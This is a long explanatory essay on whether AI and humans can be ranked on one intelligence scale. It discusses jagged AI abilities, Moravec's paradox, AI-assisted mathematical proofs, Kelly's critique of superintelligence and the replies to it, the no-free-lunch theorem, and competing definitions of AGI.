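A change of format can affect people and models differently. In one test that Haznitrama and colleagues used, the test-taker fills in the missing cell of a three-by-three grid. People get about 81% right when the cells contain shapes, but nine people who tried a version with letters and other characters got only 43 or 44%. The models generally did better with text than with pictures. The size of the gap between the human scores is uncertain because they come from different groups of people and the two versions didn't contain matching problems.

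The researchers also checked whether people and models found the same versions of the tests difficult. For eight of the ten models, the correlation with people was close to zero or negative, so these models often did relatively well where people struggled. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were exceptions, with correlations of 0.72 and 0.79. The typical correlation between two people was 0.79.

All ten models were from 2025, so their particular failures may be out of date. The two exceptions suggest that as models improve, the tasks that are hard for them may become more like the tasks that are hard for people. If so, a common scale would become more reasonable, though this agreement would not be enough to establish a cumulative scale.

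The choice of benchmarks can hide this difference. Zhu left the only benchmark with pictures out of the main analysis because including it would have cut the number of entries from 96 to at most 66. That was sensible for comparing models with each other, but it removes one of the areas where models and people are most likely to differ.

The factor also leaves out tasks that every model passes or every model fails, just as *g* leaves out recognising a cat. A task that all models fail and all people pass would matter a great deal when comparing the two, but it would not show up in a factor analysis of the models alone. It is therefore safer to start such a comparison by listing abilities separately, as Dan Hendrycks and colleagues do in their proposed AGI score.

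### Uneven abilities in one system

Researchers often call a model's abilities "jagged" when they are far above human level in some tasks and below it in others. By the summer of 2026, the best model scored about 95% on a set of graduate-level science questions. Human experts scored about 81%, and people without the right training do little better than guessing. By then, the best models had probably overtaken the average person, but not the best people, on abstract and visual puzzles that need no special knowledge.

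People can have uneven abilities like this too, and a brilliant chemist may be poor at puzzles. But the models' lead in knowledge is unusually large. No human expert knows graduate-level chemistry, biology and physics as well as a specialist in each. A person who did would almost certainly be outstanding at abstract puzzles as well, but a model with that knowledge may not be.

Some of the best recent evidence of unevenness comes from AI companies, which now give large parts of their research to their models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) measures how much coding agents speed up the company's work. (An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor.) EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that, without human help, agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that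 involved watching a model's training for signs of trouble, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

This gap alone doesn't refute a cumulative scale. More test-takers should pass an easier task, and engineers would probably also say that watching a training run is easier than writing fast, reliable code for serving a model. We would need to know how well people do at the same tasks to show that the agents' profile differs from a person's. OpenAI's researchers may also have given the agents different sorts of problems in the two areas, such as routine monitoring tasks but only the most difficult coding tasks.

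The time that people need for a task gives a rough check. EconoTimes reports these estimates for tasks of two different lengths:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, the agents' success rate was 11 percentage points lower on tasks that would take a person twice as long. It was 54 points higher on monitoring than on serving code. If each doubling in length lowered the rate by 11 points, the serving tasks would have to take people about 30 times as long as the monitoring tasks to explain that gap. That is possible, since checking on a training run may take minutes, but it seems more likely that the agents are better suited to monitoring.

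The table also shows how quickly the profile changes. In October the agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) also reports fast progress, and warns that these abilities are becoming harder to measure. A list of what AI can't do is therefore likely to go out of date within months. But progress doesn't have to make a profile more even. If the agents' success at both kinds of task rose by 15 points, the gap would stay the same.

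Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI still describes people as central to AI development. Agents' uneven success rates help explain why. Suppose a project requires one monitoring task, which agents complete 79% of the time, and one serving-code task, which they complete 25% of the time. If success at one doesn't affect the other, an agent would complete both about 20% of the time. Perfect monitoring would raise this only to 25%, but a person who always got the serving code right would raise it to 79%.

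The agents' overall success rate depends on the mixture of tasks. If nine-tenths of a company's tasks were monitoring and the rest were serving code, the agents would succeed 74% of the time. If the proportions were reversed, they would succeed 30% of the time. An engineer who succeeded at 60% of each kind of task would rank below the agents at the first company and above them at the second.

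## What the machine cases share and where they differ

Language models can attempt almost any task, while a calculator, a disk drive, a racing drone and a chess program each do one kind of task. All five outdo people at some task, but by very different margins and for different reasons.

| | Lead over people | Main causes | How far the ability transfers | What the machine lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
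| Arithmetic | Trillions of times as fast | Exact steps, speed | To any problem that someone has turned into sums | A way to choose the right sum |
| Memory | Tens of millions of times as many digits | Exact steps, cheap copying | To any data | Easy recall from a hint |
| Reaction time | About five times as fast in drone racing | Speed, practice in simulation | Hardly beyond the conditions it trained for | Recovery from crashes and surprises |
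| Games | Roughly 850 rating points in chess | Clear measure of success, unlimited practice, speed | To one game, though the training method works for several | Explanations and, in Go, a defence against some odd attacks |
| Language models | Far ahead in breadth of knowledge, behind on some tasks | Cheap copying, practice on text and checkable problems | To most tasks that people can describe in words | Lasting learning from experience |

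Arithmetic and storage depend mostly on exact steps. Once somebody has written a procedure that needs no judgement, a machine can repeat it billions of times with hardly any errors, and a faster machine can repeat it more often. Speed and reliability don't help when nobody can write the procedure down, as with recognising a cat.

Copying a trained machine spreads the cost of its learning across all the copies. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) counted this as a big practical difference between robots and animals. If training costs $100 million and a company runs a million copies, the cost is $100 per copy, so the company can spend far more on training than anyone could spend on one pupil's education.

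Machines learn best when they have both a clear measure of success and unlimited practice. A chess program can play itself millions of times because each game takes little computing time, and it improves because the rules determine who won. Text gives language models similar advantages. In training, a model predicts the next token, the real text shows whether it was right, and the internet supplies trillions of examples. There is no comparable record of how people move their fingers when they fold a shirt.

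### Moravec's paradox

None of these causes has much to do with how hard people find a task. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it was fairly easy to make computers do as well as adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move. This mismatch is now known as Moravec's paradox.

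His explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has had time to make them extremely good at both, and people do them without noticing the effort. He guessed that abstract thought was less than 100,000 years old. He thought it wasn't especially difficult and only seemed so because people are bad at it.

Ten years later he put numbers on this. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. The retina seems to make a million such detections ten times a second, so matching it would take a billion instructions a second. He took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take 100 trillion instructions a second, while a person doing sums manages less than one.

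Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* has a good analogy for this gap. A girl owns an expensive gaming computer, but her parents have locked it so it only runs Minecraft. She needs a calculator for her homework, so she builds one out of Minecraft blocks. The calculator does a couple of operations a second, however fast the computer is.

Moravec also imagined human abilities as a landscape. Arithmetic and rote memorisation are lowlands, chess and theorem proving are foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are high peaks. Improving computers are like rising water, which began to cover the lowlands around 1950 and had reached the foothills by 1998. At that rate, he expected it to cover the peaks within another half century. This picture still ranks tasks in a single order, though not the order that people would choose.

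### How the predictions turned out

Moravec's hardware forecast was good. He expected home computers to reach 100 trillion instructions a second before 2030, and a $2,000 graphics card from 2025 does roughly that many simple operations. But robots with human skills didn't arrive with that hardware, so building them must take more than computing power.

Better methods can also reduce the computing power a task requires. Moravec estimated that Deep Blue ran the equivalent of 3 trillion instructions a second when it beat Kasparov in 1997. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, a program running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw. It examined fewer than 20,000 positions a second, a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's rate.

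Moravec was partly right about the order in which machines would acquire human skills. He thought they would be able to talk as intelligently as any human on any subject once they had mastered the skills hardest for them. But language models could converse fluently by 2023, when robots still couldn't reliably tidy a stranger's kitchen. Children learn to talk without lessons, so language is an exception to the expectation that machines would acquire effortless human skills last.

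Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, defends the evolutionary account by looking at how long ago a skill evolved instead of the effort it takes. Language is recent compared with walking, so machines should have mastered it sooner, and they did. Vision fits less well, because animals have had eyes for more than 500 million years, yet programs became good at naming objects in photographs about a decade before they could hold a conversation. Naming objects is only a small part of seeing, though, so this isn't a decisive counterexample.

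Erdil disputes Moravec's claim that the brain has a billion years of experience encoded in it. The human genome contains about 6 billion bits, and storing even one bit for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses would take more than 10,000 times as much. Erdil concludes that evolution shaped the brain's layout and its way of learning, and that people acquire most of the detail during their lives. If that's right, a better learning method could give machines evolutionarily old skills quite suddenly.

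In December 2024 Erdil predicted that AI would take over abstract mathematics and software engineering before the work of mechanics, plumbers and surgeons. Two years later that looks right, but it was a fairly safe prediction because OpenAI had announced a model with record scores in mathematics and programming a week before Erdil made it.

### Tasks that researchers ignore

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) that nobody has tested the paradox, and that it mostly reflects what AI researchers choose to work on. Researchers are bored by tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as noughts and crosses, and they mostly avoid tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs. That leaves tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other.

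Suppose there are 400 tasks, each either easy or hard for people and either easy or hard for machines, with 100 tasks in each of the four combinations. The correlation between human and machine difficulty is then zero. If researchers discuss all 200 tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, but only 20 of the 200 that are easy for both or hard for both, the correlation among the tasks they discuss is −0.82.

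Moravec's own history of the field supports part of this objection. From 1960 to 1990, most AI researchers used computers that ran about a million instructions a second, while chess programmers got supercomputers because sponsors wanted the publicity. Machines might have mastered chess later, relative to other skills, if fewer companies had cared about the game.

But companies have also spent billions of dollars on robots and self-driving cars, so lack of interest doesn't explain why those were slow to arrive. The objection doesn't make a cumulative scale work either, because a single pair of tasks is enough to rule one out if people are ahead on one task and machines on the other.

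### Mathematics as a test

Narayanan suggests that the lack of a way to check answers may be what limits AI's reasoning. A program can't write millions of legal arguments and find out immediately which ones are good. If this is the main obstacle, AI should do well at mathematics, which people find very hard, because a computer can check a proof.

Mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. The proof is 17 million lines long, but *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that checking it took only a day. Dozens of people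 compiled the code, two tools confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent checkers accepted the proof.

AI had already settled other famous problems that autumn. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, and wrote its results in Lean (early account in Computational Complexity, 2026). Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger solution on the same day as the Riemann proof. Only five months before that, the best model had solved 6 of 10 problems in the First Proof test, and Castelvecchi (2026) reported in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* that AI fell short of top mathematicians.

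In October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases, and that each result took about three hours of ordinary computing on average. But OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems, and more than nine in ten produced no result, so a clear measure of success evidently isn't enough by itself.

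People could suspect that AI was solving famous problems that happened to suit it, which would be another case of Narayanan's selection effect. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), answers that the Riemann hypothesis was the problem people had most often named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. He expects the same methods to work for anything that can definitely be tested.

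The Riemann proof was the joint work of Levent Alpöge and Claude. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, stresses that Alpöge guided Claude for months and thinks current AI couldn't have managed without him. That may be true of this proof, but Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. Lean can only check whether a proof is correct, not suggest which approach to try next.

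The search for unusual elliptic curves shows this limit more clearly. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form *y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b*. Its rank is the number of independent starting points needed to generate all its solutions in fractions, apart from a finite number. Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and he and Zev Klagsbrun reached 29 in 2024. Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* that Claude beat that record within days.

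Konstantin Kakaes reports in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that the record rank was 32 by November 2026. One participant estimated that the searchers had checked about 10 billion billion curves and found three of rank at least 32. All the new records depend on a technique that Elkies invented in 2006, although the same participant has found several new surfaces to use it on.

Mathematicians would most like to know whether ranks can grow without limit. More searching can't settle that, because a curve of rank 33 would show only that the limit, if there is one, is at least 33. A rising score on the search therefore doesn't measure progress on the question. Two of the record holders told Quanta that the question seems to need a new idea, and that they had seen no sign of one from any person or computer. AI may yet find one, since Alpöge released the Riemann proof the day after Quanta's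 report appeared.

### Driving and housework

Driving has a clear measure of success too, but the feedback is slow. American drivers travel about 80 million miles for every road death, so a developer can't learn to prevent deaths just by counting them. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, started testing on public roads more than 15 years ago, whereas AlphaZero learned chess in nine hours.

Waymo's cars now have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, according to the company's published safety data. But in December 2025 the company issued a software recall because some of its cars had driven past stopped school buses. Slate Star Codex described a similar mix of strengths and weaknesses in 2017, when self-driving cars already had faster reflexes than people but coped worse with strange conditions.

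Housework has almost none of the advantages of chess. No exact procedure exists for tidying a room, and no rule determines when it is tidy. Practice is also slow. A robot that folded one shirt a minute, day and night, would need over 80 years to make as many attempts as AlphaZero played games in training. Developers can use simulations or more robots, but cloth is much harder to simulate than a chessboard.

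Goldfeder and colleagues mention Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's test, in which a machine has to make coffee in a random kitchen. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 household robot, but planned to have remote human operators help with chores it hadn't learned. Three months later Narayanan said people were still waiting for robots that fold clothes and load dishwashers.

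### How poor a guide human difficulty is

Erdil writes that human and machine difficulty correlate "at best weakly", but gives no number. A rough one is possible for six tasks, listed here from easiest to hardest for people:

| Task | When machines could do it | Order for machines |
|---|---|---|
| Naming objects in photographs | 2010s | 3 |
| Conversing in writing | Early 2020s | 4 |
| Tidying a stranger's kitchen | Not yet reliably | 6 |
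| Multiplying ten-digit numbers without paper | 1940s | 1 |
| Playing chess at world-champion level | 1997 | 2 |
| Proving the Riemann hypothesis | 2026, with human guidance | 5 |

The correlation between the tasks' order of difficulty for people and their order for machines is −0.03, or practically zero. Without the Riemann hypothesis it is −0.5, the pattern known as Moravec's paradox, and without the kitchen it is 0.2. Six hand-picked tasks can't establish the true figure, and adding tasks that are easy or hard for both would raise it. But adding tasks could not turn this list into a cumulative scale, because machines can multiply the numbers but can't tidy the kitchen, while most people can tidy the kitchen but can't multiply the numbers.

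Knowing that a four-year-old can do something barely helps predict whether a machine can, but within one field, how hard a task is for people is a much better guide to how hard it is for AI. In 2025 METR found that the time people needed for a task, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for about 83% of the variation in AI models' average success across a set of mostly software tasks. So if one programming job takes an engineer ten minutes and another takes a day, the second will probably be harder for AI too.

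## Whether "smarter than humans" makes sense without a single scale

AI has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but no robot can reliably tidy a stranger's kitchen. With abilities this uneven, it may seem pointless to ask whether a machine is smarter than a person. Kelly (2017) argued as much in the online magazine Backchannel, in an essay that also appears on his site, The Technium. In outline, the argument is:

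1. Intelligence consists of many kinds of thinking, such as deduction, spatial reasoning and short-term memory, and nobody has a common measure for them.
2. "Smarter than humans" is therefore a meaningless concept.
3. Every design involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything can't do each thing as well as a specialist.
4. Machines will therefore exceed people in many dimensions, but no single machine will do everything better.

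Kelly compares this with physical work. After two centuries of industry, machines can outrun, outlift or outcut any person, but no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does. He expects AI to be "extra-human" rather than superhuman, though he admits he could be wrong and that someone might discover a universal measure of intelligence.

Kelly's two conclusions are inconsistent. If "smarter than humans" had no meaning, nobody could predict whether machines would become smarter. But Kelly predicts that no machine will dominate people. Since that prediction could turn out to be false, "smarter than humans" has at least one clear meaning.

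### Centre fielders and lamp posts

The computer scientist Ed Felten replied to Kelly in Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* that one mind could be ahead of another on every dimension of intelligence. He compared this to playing centre field in baseball, which takes several skills, including running, throwing, and hitting with accuracy and power. Every major-league centre fielder is far better than Felten at all of them, so nobody has to weigh one skill against another to see who is the better player.

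A reader objected that people know which skills make a good centre fielder but not which ones make up intelligence. This is fair, because a machine that dominates people on one list of tasks may not dominate them on a longer one. The objection shows that a machine's dominance over people would be hard to establish, but it doesn't show that the idea makes no sense.

Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues (2017) parodied this kind of reasoning in *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, dated 1 April, a few weeks before Kelly's essay appeared. They give seven arguments that no machine can ever be larger than a human. One is that "human-level largeness" has no meaning, because it could refer to height, weight, volume or even the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height, and any machine will be larger than people on some measures and smaller on others. They concede in a footnote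 that lamp posts already exceed human size "in narrow dimensions".

The joke works because a bus is obviously larger than a person. It is longer, wider, taller and heavier. A bus is also obviously larger than a lamp post, although the lamp post is taller. People can therefore agree that one thing is larger than another even when it isn't greater on every measure.

Size is easier to compare than intelligence, though, because it has only a few common measures and they usually rise together. Mental abilities rise together among people, but not across minds as different as a calculator and a child. So the parody shows that a comparison can be meaningful even with many measures, but it doesn't show that machines and people will be as easy to compare as buses and people.

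### Humans and chimpanzees

People often call one mind smarter than another without claiming that it is better at everything. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes this point against Kelly in a 2019 article, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. He writes that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, so Kelly would have to say that humans aren't smarter than chimpanzees. Russell calls this "cold comfort" to the chimpanzees, whose survival depends on what humans decide. His example is doubtful, because two people matched the chimpanzee Ayumu on his memory task after practising it. But the argument would work with any ability at which an animal beats people, such as a bat's sonar.

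Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, also accept that intelligence isn't a single quantity. But in *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they see "a clear and qualitative gap" between humans and chimpanzees. Humans reached the moon despite their mental limitations, and a machine with limitations of its own could still far surpass humans.

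Part of that gap comes from what people achieve together. Kaura notes in *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* that no individual starting from scratch could have accomplished any of humanity's most impressive feats. A person who grew up without language, tools or teaching might not outlive a chimpanzee in a forest. So when we say that humans are smarter than chimpanzees, we are partly comparing a civilisation with an animal. Similarly, thousands of AI systems that shared what they learned might outdo human scientists even if one of them alone could not.

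The example also leaves open how far abilities could exceed the human level. Kelly asks why people couldn't already be at the maximum, or close to it. In arithmetic and chess, they clearly weren't. For other abilities it's harder to tell, but Kaura lists several limits that apply only to biology. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, the brain has to run on the energy in food, and much smaller neurons would often fire at random. Computers have limits too, but there is no reason to expect those limits to fall at the human level.

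### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue more carefully against a single scale. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and it is more general if it covers a broader range of goals and environments. Expressing this as one number would require a weighted index of every type of task. If one such index gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, there will always be another that is about as plausible and gives a very different number.

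They don't think using humans as the standard solves the problem. People can't detect electric fields in water, and they would fail at nearly everything in the deep sea. Calling a language model unintelligent because it fails in a desert without electricity would be as unfair as a dolphin blaming people for their poor skills in the ocean.

This is a strong argument against precise scores, but many comparisons don't need them. When weighting the invented marks for the calculator, the adult and the child, reasonable people might give arithmetic anything from 5% to 30% of the weight and split the rest equally between memory and planning.

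| | Index with arithmetic at 5% | Index with arithmetic at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 58.0 | 48.0 |
| Child | 28.8 | 22.5 |
| Calculator | 5.0 | 30.0 |

The adult comes first throughout this range, though not by beating the calculator at everything. Only the child and the calculator change places. So the adult can be more intelligent than the calculator on every reasonable weighting, even if no weighting is the correct one. Chilson and Schwitzgebel rely on this kind of agreement themselves when they call chess machines narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness".

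They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence" that combines superhuman abilities with failures few people would show. They build on the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider, who calls AI a "savant system" if it exceeds people in at least one ability and falls short of them in others. Schneider counts chatbots as savant systems. To make a chatbot match an ordinary person, its developers would have to fix its weaknesses and also make it worse at what it does best. She warns that people who expect AI to act just like a human before it becomes superintelligent might be caught off guard.

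If AI is strange in this way, one bizarre mistake doesn't show that it lacks general ability. People fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that they lack general intelligence. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet an image-recognition program mislabels it. Critics took this as evidence that such programs don't understand what they are labelling, but in 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the programs were responding consistently to features that people can't see.

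A single success is also weak evidence that a machine is smarter than humans. Language models can beat the average person on IQ tests, but we can't infer much from these scores about whether a model has the other abilities that people with high scores tend to have.

A single failure can still matter a great deal in practice. KataGo is a superb Go player, but it has trouble with rings of stones, and anyone who knows how to exploit this may be able to beat it repeatedly. If the program controlled something important, this weakness could outweigh its strengths.

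Chilson and Schwitzgebel also predict that people will probably stay better than machines at some things for as long as the two have different architectures. That isn't a safe inference, because one method can be better in every case even though different methods tend to produce different mistakes. A calculator works nothing like a brain, for example, yet people aren't better than it at any kind of long multiplication.

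### Trade-offs and the no-free-lunch theorem

Kelly's other premise is that trade-offs prevent any mind from excelling at everything. Goldfeder and colleagues agree, and argue that the AI that predicts protein structures shouldn't also be the one that folds laundry. They appeal to the no-free-lunch theorem. Wolpert, one of the mathematicians behind it, explains in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that if every possible problem is equally likely, all methods of learning or searching perform equally well on average on new cases.

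Suppose there are three boxes in a row, each either full or empty. A player looks into the first two and guesses what is in the third. The eight possible arrangements form four pairs that differ only in the third box, so any rule for guessing is right in exactly four of the eight. Always guessing that the third box matches the second does no better than always guessing the opposite.

But this depends on all eight arrangements being equally likely. If whoever packs the boxes always fills all of them or none, the first player is always right and the second always wrong. The theorem shows that a method succeeds only if it suits the problems it is used on. Wolpert stresses that the theorem doesn't imply that real problems are spread evenly over all the possibilities.

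Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, explain when all search methods tie. With a finite set of equally likely problems, they tie only if shuffling the values in any problem always gives another problem in the set. Searching for the highest point in a landscape doesn't meet this condition, because shuffling the heights of every square metre would put peaks next to pits, unlike in any real landscape. Real landscapes are smoother, so walking uphill is a sensible way to look for a peak. Igel and Toussaint report that the problems people face in practice are also unlikely to meet the condition.

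The theorem does rule out a mind that is best at every possible problem. But it applies to brains as much as to computers. Averaged over all possible problems, a human would do no better than a chimpanzee or random guessing. Humans still do far better than chimpanzees at science and engineering, so the theorem doesn't rule out a machine that does better than humans at them.

Limited resources are a better reason to expect trade-offs. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a system that concentrates its energy on a few tasks should beat one that spreads the same energy over many. Training a model on one task can also make it worse at another. But these limits only keep one system from beating another at everything when the two have similar resources. Suppose skill at a task equals the resources put into it, and a person with 100 units puts 60 into one task and 40 into another. A machine with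 1,000 units faces the same trade-off, but it can put 300 into the first task and 700 into the second and win at both. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, while a large data centre can use 100 million.

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel defended the trade-off argument by comparing mental abilities to sliders, where raising one mostly lowers others. Kaura replies that people who are better at one ability tend to be better at the others. That is true, but it doesn't rule out trade-offs. Richer households spend more on both housing and travel, even though each household must spend less on one to spend more on the other.

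A machine also doesn't have to beat every specialist machine to beat people. A general system that played chess like a human rated 3000 would be a clear favourite against Carlsen, but would lose to Stockfish nearly every time. It could also pass the game to Stockfish. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that a general system can regain the benefits of specialising by sending each task to a dedicated part of itself. They may be right that engineers should build specialists, but that doesn't rule out a collection of specialists under common control surpassing people.

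### Growth without a single scale

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than humans could design an even better one, which could do the same in turn. This seems to require a single quantity that keeps growing. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, shows how to make the argument without one. He assumes three things:

- There is some capacity, G, such that having more of it brings a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with G.
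- People can create a system that has more G than they do.
- Enough of an increase in G will also increase some other capacity, H, that people care about.

For example, G could be programming ability and H a particular kind of reasoning. Suppose people create a system 10% better at programming than they are, and each system then creates another 10% better than itself. The 49th system would be more than 100 times as good as people, because 1.1⁴⁹ is about 107. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the total improvement levels off at about 21%. Chalmers thinks proportionate gains are plausible, but he regards diminishing returns as one of the more serious objections.

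Systems that get better at programming might also not get much better at anything else. Chalmers leaves open whether improving one ability improves others, but he points out that it could help indirectly by making systems better at creating other systems that have those abilities. Stockfish's programmers, for example, wrote a program that plays chess far better than they do.

His version still needs a way to measure G, and programming itself involves several skills. OpenAI's agents were much better at monitoring training runs than at writing the code that serves models to users. If agents improved only at monitoring, people would still have to do the other work, and their speed would limit progress.

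The choice of units also matters. On a logarithmic scale, 10% growth adds the same amount each time, so it looks steady rather than explosive. Chalmers concedes that rescaling the measure can make the argument fail, and wants a measure that fits people's intuitive sense of intelligence. It might be better to check what each new system can do, such as which problems it solves that the previous one couldn't. The argument depends on comparable successes at improving AI, not on a ranking of all minds.

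### LeCun and Hassabis on general intelligence

Kelly also denies that people have general-purpose minds, and the AI pioneer Yann LeCun agrees. In December 2025, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun said on a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence" and that people only think of themselves as general. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes an earlier talk in Paris in which he called human intelligence "quite specialized" and AGI a misnomer.

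Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence would mean acting intelligently in every computable environment. Hassabis uses "general intelligence" to mean the ability to learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He regards brains as approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer, described by Alan Turing in 1936, that can carry out any step-by-step procedure.

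LeCun answered in a paper with Goldfeder and colleagues. They argue that people have finite time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. A simple calculation supports this. There are 2⁴⁹ ways to colour a 7 by 7 grid of squares black or white. Someone who had to learn an arbitrary "yes" or "no" for each picture, with no pattern to help, would need to store about 563 trillion bits, more than the 470 trillion in the synapse-based estimate for the whole brain. For an 8 by 8 grid, a computer would need 2.3 million one-terabyte drives to store the answers.

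But Hassabis had already accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. He and LeCun also agree that people play chess worse than computers. LeCun takes this as a sign of how specialised people are, while Hassabis finds it remarkable that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess. Their disagreement is therefore partly about whether such a mind should be called "general".

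Hassabis's definition is also too broad to show much about what people can do in practice. With enough paper and time, a person could carry out Deep Blue's calculations by hand, but at one position a minute, one second of its work would take about 380 years. Garfinkel and colleagues parody a similar argument by crediting humans with "universal largeness", since people can always stand on a chair or on one another's shoulders.

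Researchers disagree about how far human learning extends. Goldfeder and colleagues think people adapt well only within the range of tasks they evolved to handle, while Hassabis cites modern science and the Boeing 747 as evidence of a wider range. Reading supports Hassabis, because most children can learn it even though writing is only about 5,000 years old. But people who practice mental arithmetic daily for years are still far slower than a 1940s computer, which supports the narrower view. Neither example shows how people would do on tasks unlike any they have met before. To find out, researchers could measure how much people and machines improve at such tasks with the same amount of practice.

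They also disagree about how soon AGI might arrive. LeCun called predictions of AGI within a year or two "complete delusion", whereas The Decoder later reported that Hassabis thought it possible within five years. But Fortune (2026) reported that in January both men said large language models were not a path to human-level intelligence. The disagreement over dates is also partly about definitions. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini programme, said he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years ago, according to The Decoder.

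### What remains of the two positions

Kelly is right that some common claims depend on a scale that nobody has justified. No one can say that a machine is twice as intelligent as a person, or name the day when AI will overtake humanity, without choosing tasks, weights and units. His prediction that no machine will do everything better than people was also still correct in late 2026. This was because machines still couldn't do some things people can, not because trade-offs or a theorem made such a machine impossible.

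His critics are right that "smarter than humans" can still be true or false. It could mean that a machine beats people at every task on a stated list, or that it scores higher overall under every reasonable weighting of those tasks. The first condition could take much longer to meet. Suppose AI overtakes people in science in one year, in business the next and in housework 20 years later. It would be ahead on all three only in the final year, but most of the consequences for scientists and businesses would have come two decades earlier.

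## What surpassing humans in general could mean

Beating people at every task on a list is one way to surpass humans in general. Researchers have proposed several others, mostly as definitions of AGI or superintelligence. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), the physicist Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, came up with it independently in 2001. People still disagree about what the term means, largely because their definitions combine abilities in different ways.

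### Better at everything, or almost everything

In 1965 I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". By this definition, the machine must be far better than the best human at every intellectual activity, however trivial. It would have to beat the best chess player at chess and the best poet at poetry, though nobody is the best at both.

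Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition of superintelligence allows some exceptions, because it requires only that an intellect greatly exceed people in "virtually all domains of interest". But the number of exceptions depends on how finely we divide the domains. Suppose a machine is ahead of people in 19 of 20 domains, or 95%, and behind only in social skills. That sounds like virtually all. If we split social skills into ten domains, such as comforting, negotiating and spotting a lie, the same machine is ahead in only 19 of 29, or 66%.

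Some forecasters use exact thresholds instead. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel that defines AGI as AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person. In spring 2026, the panel's median forecast for this was 2050 (Lee, 2026, *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*). Someone still has to list the tasks before anyone can check whether AI has reached 90%.

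### An average over every computable task

Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence avoids choosing a list by including every task that a computer could set. Each task is an environment that gives an agent observations and rewards in response to its actions. An agent π has the score

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ. *V*(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces μ, so simple environments count for more. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, while one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million.

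Nobody can calculate this score, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, use it only as a rough guide to what more intelligence would mean.

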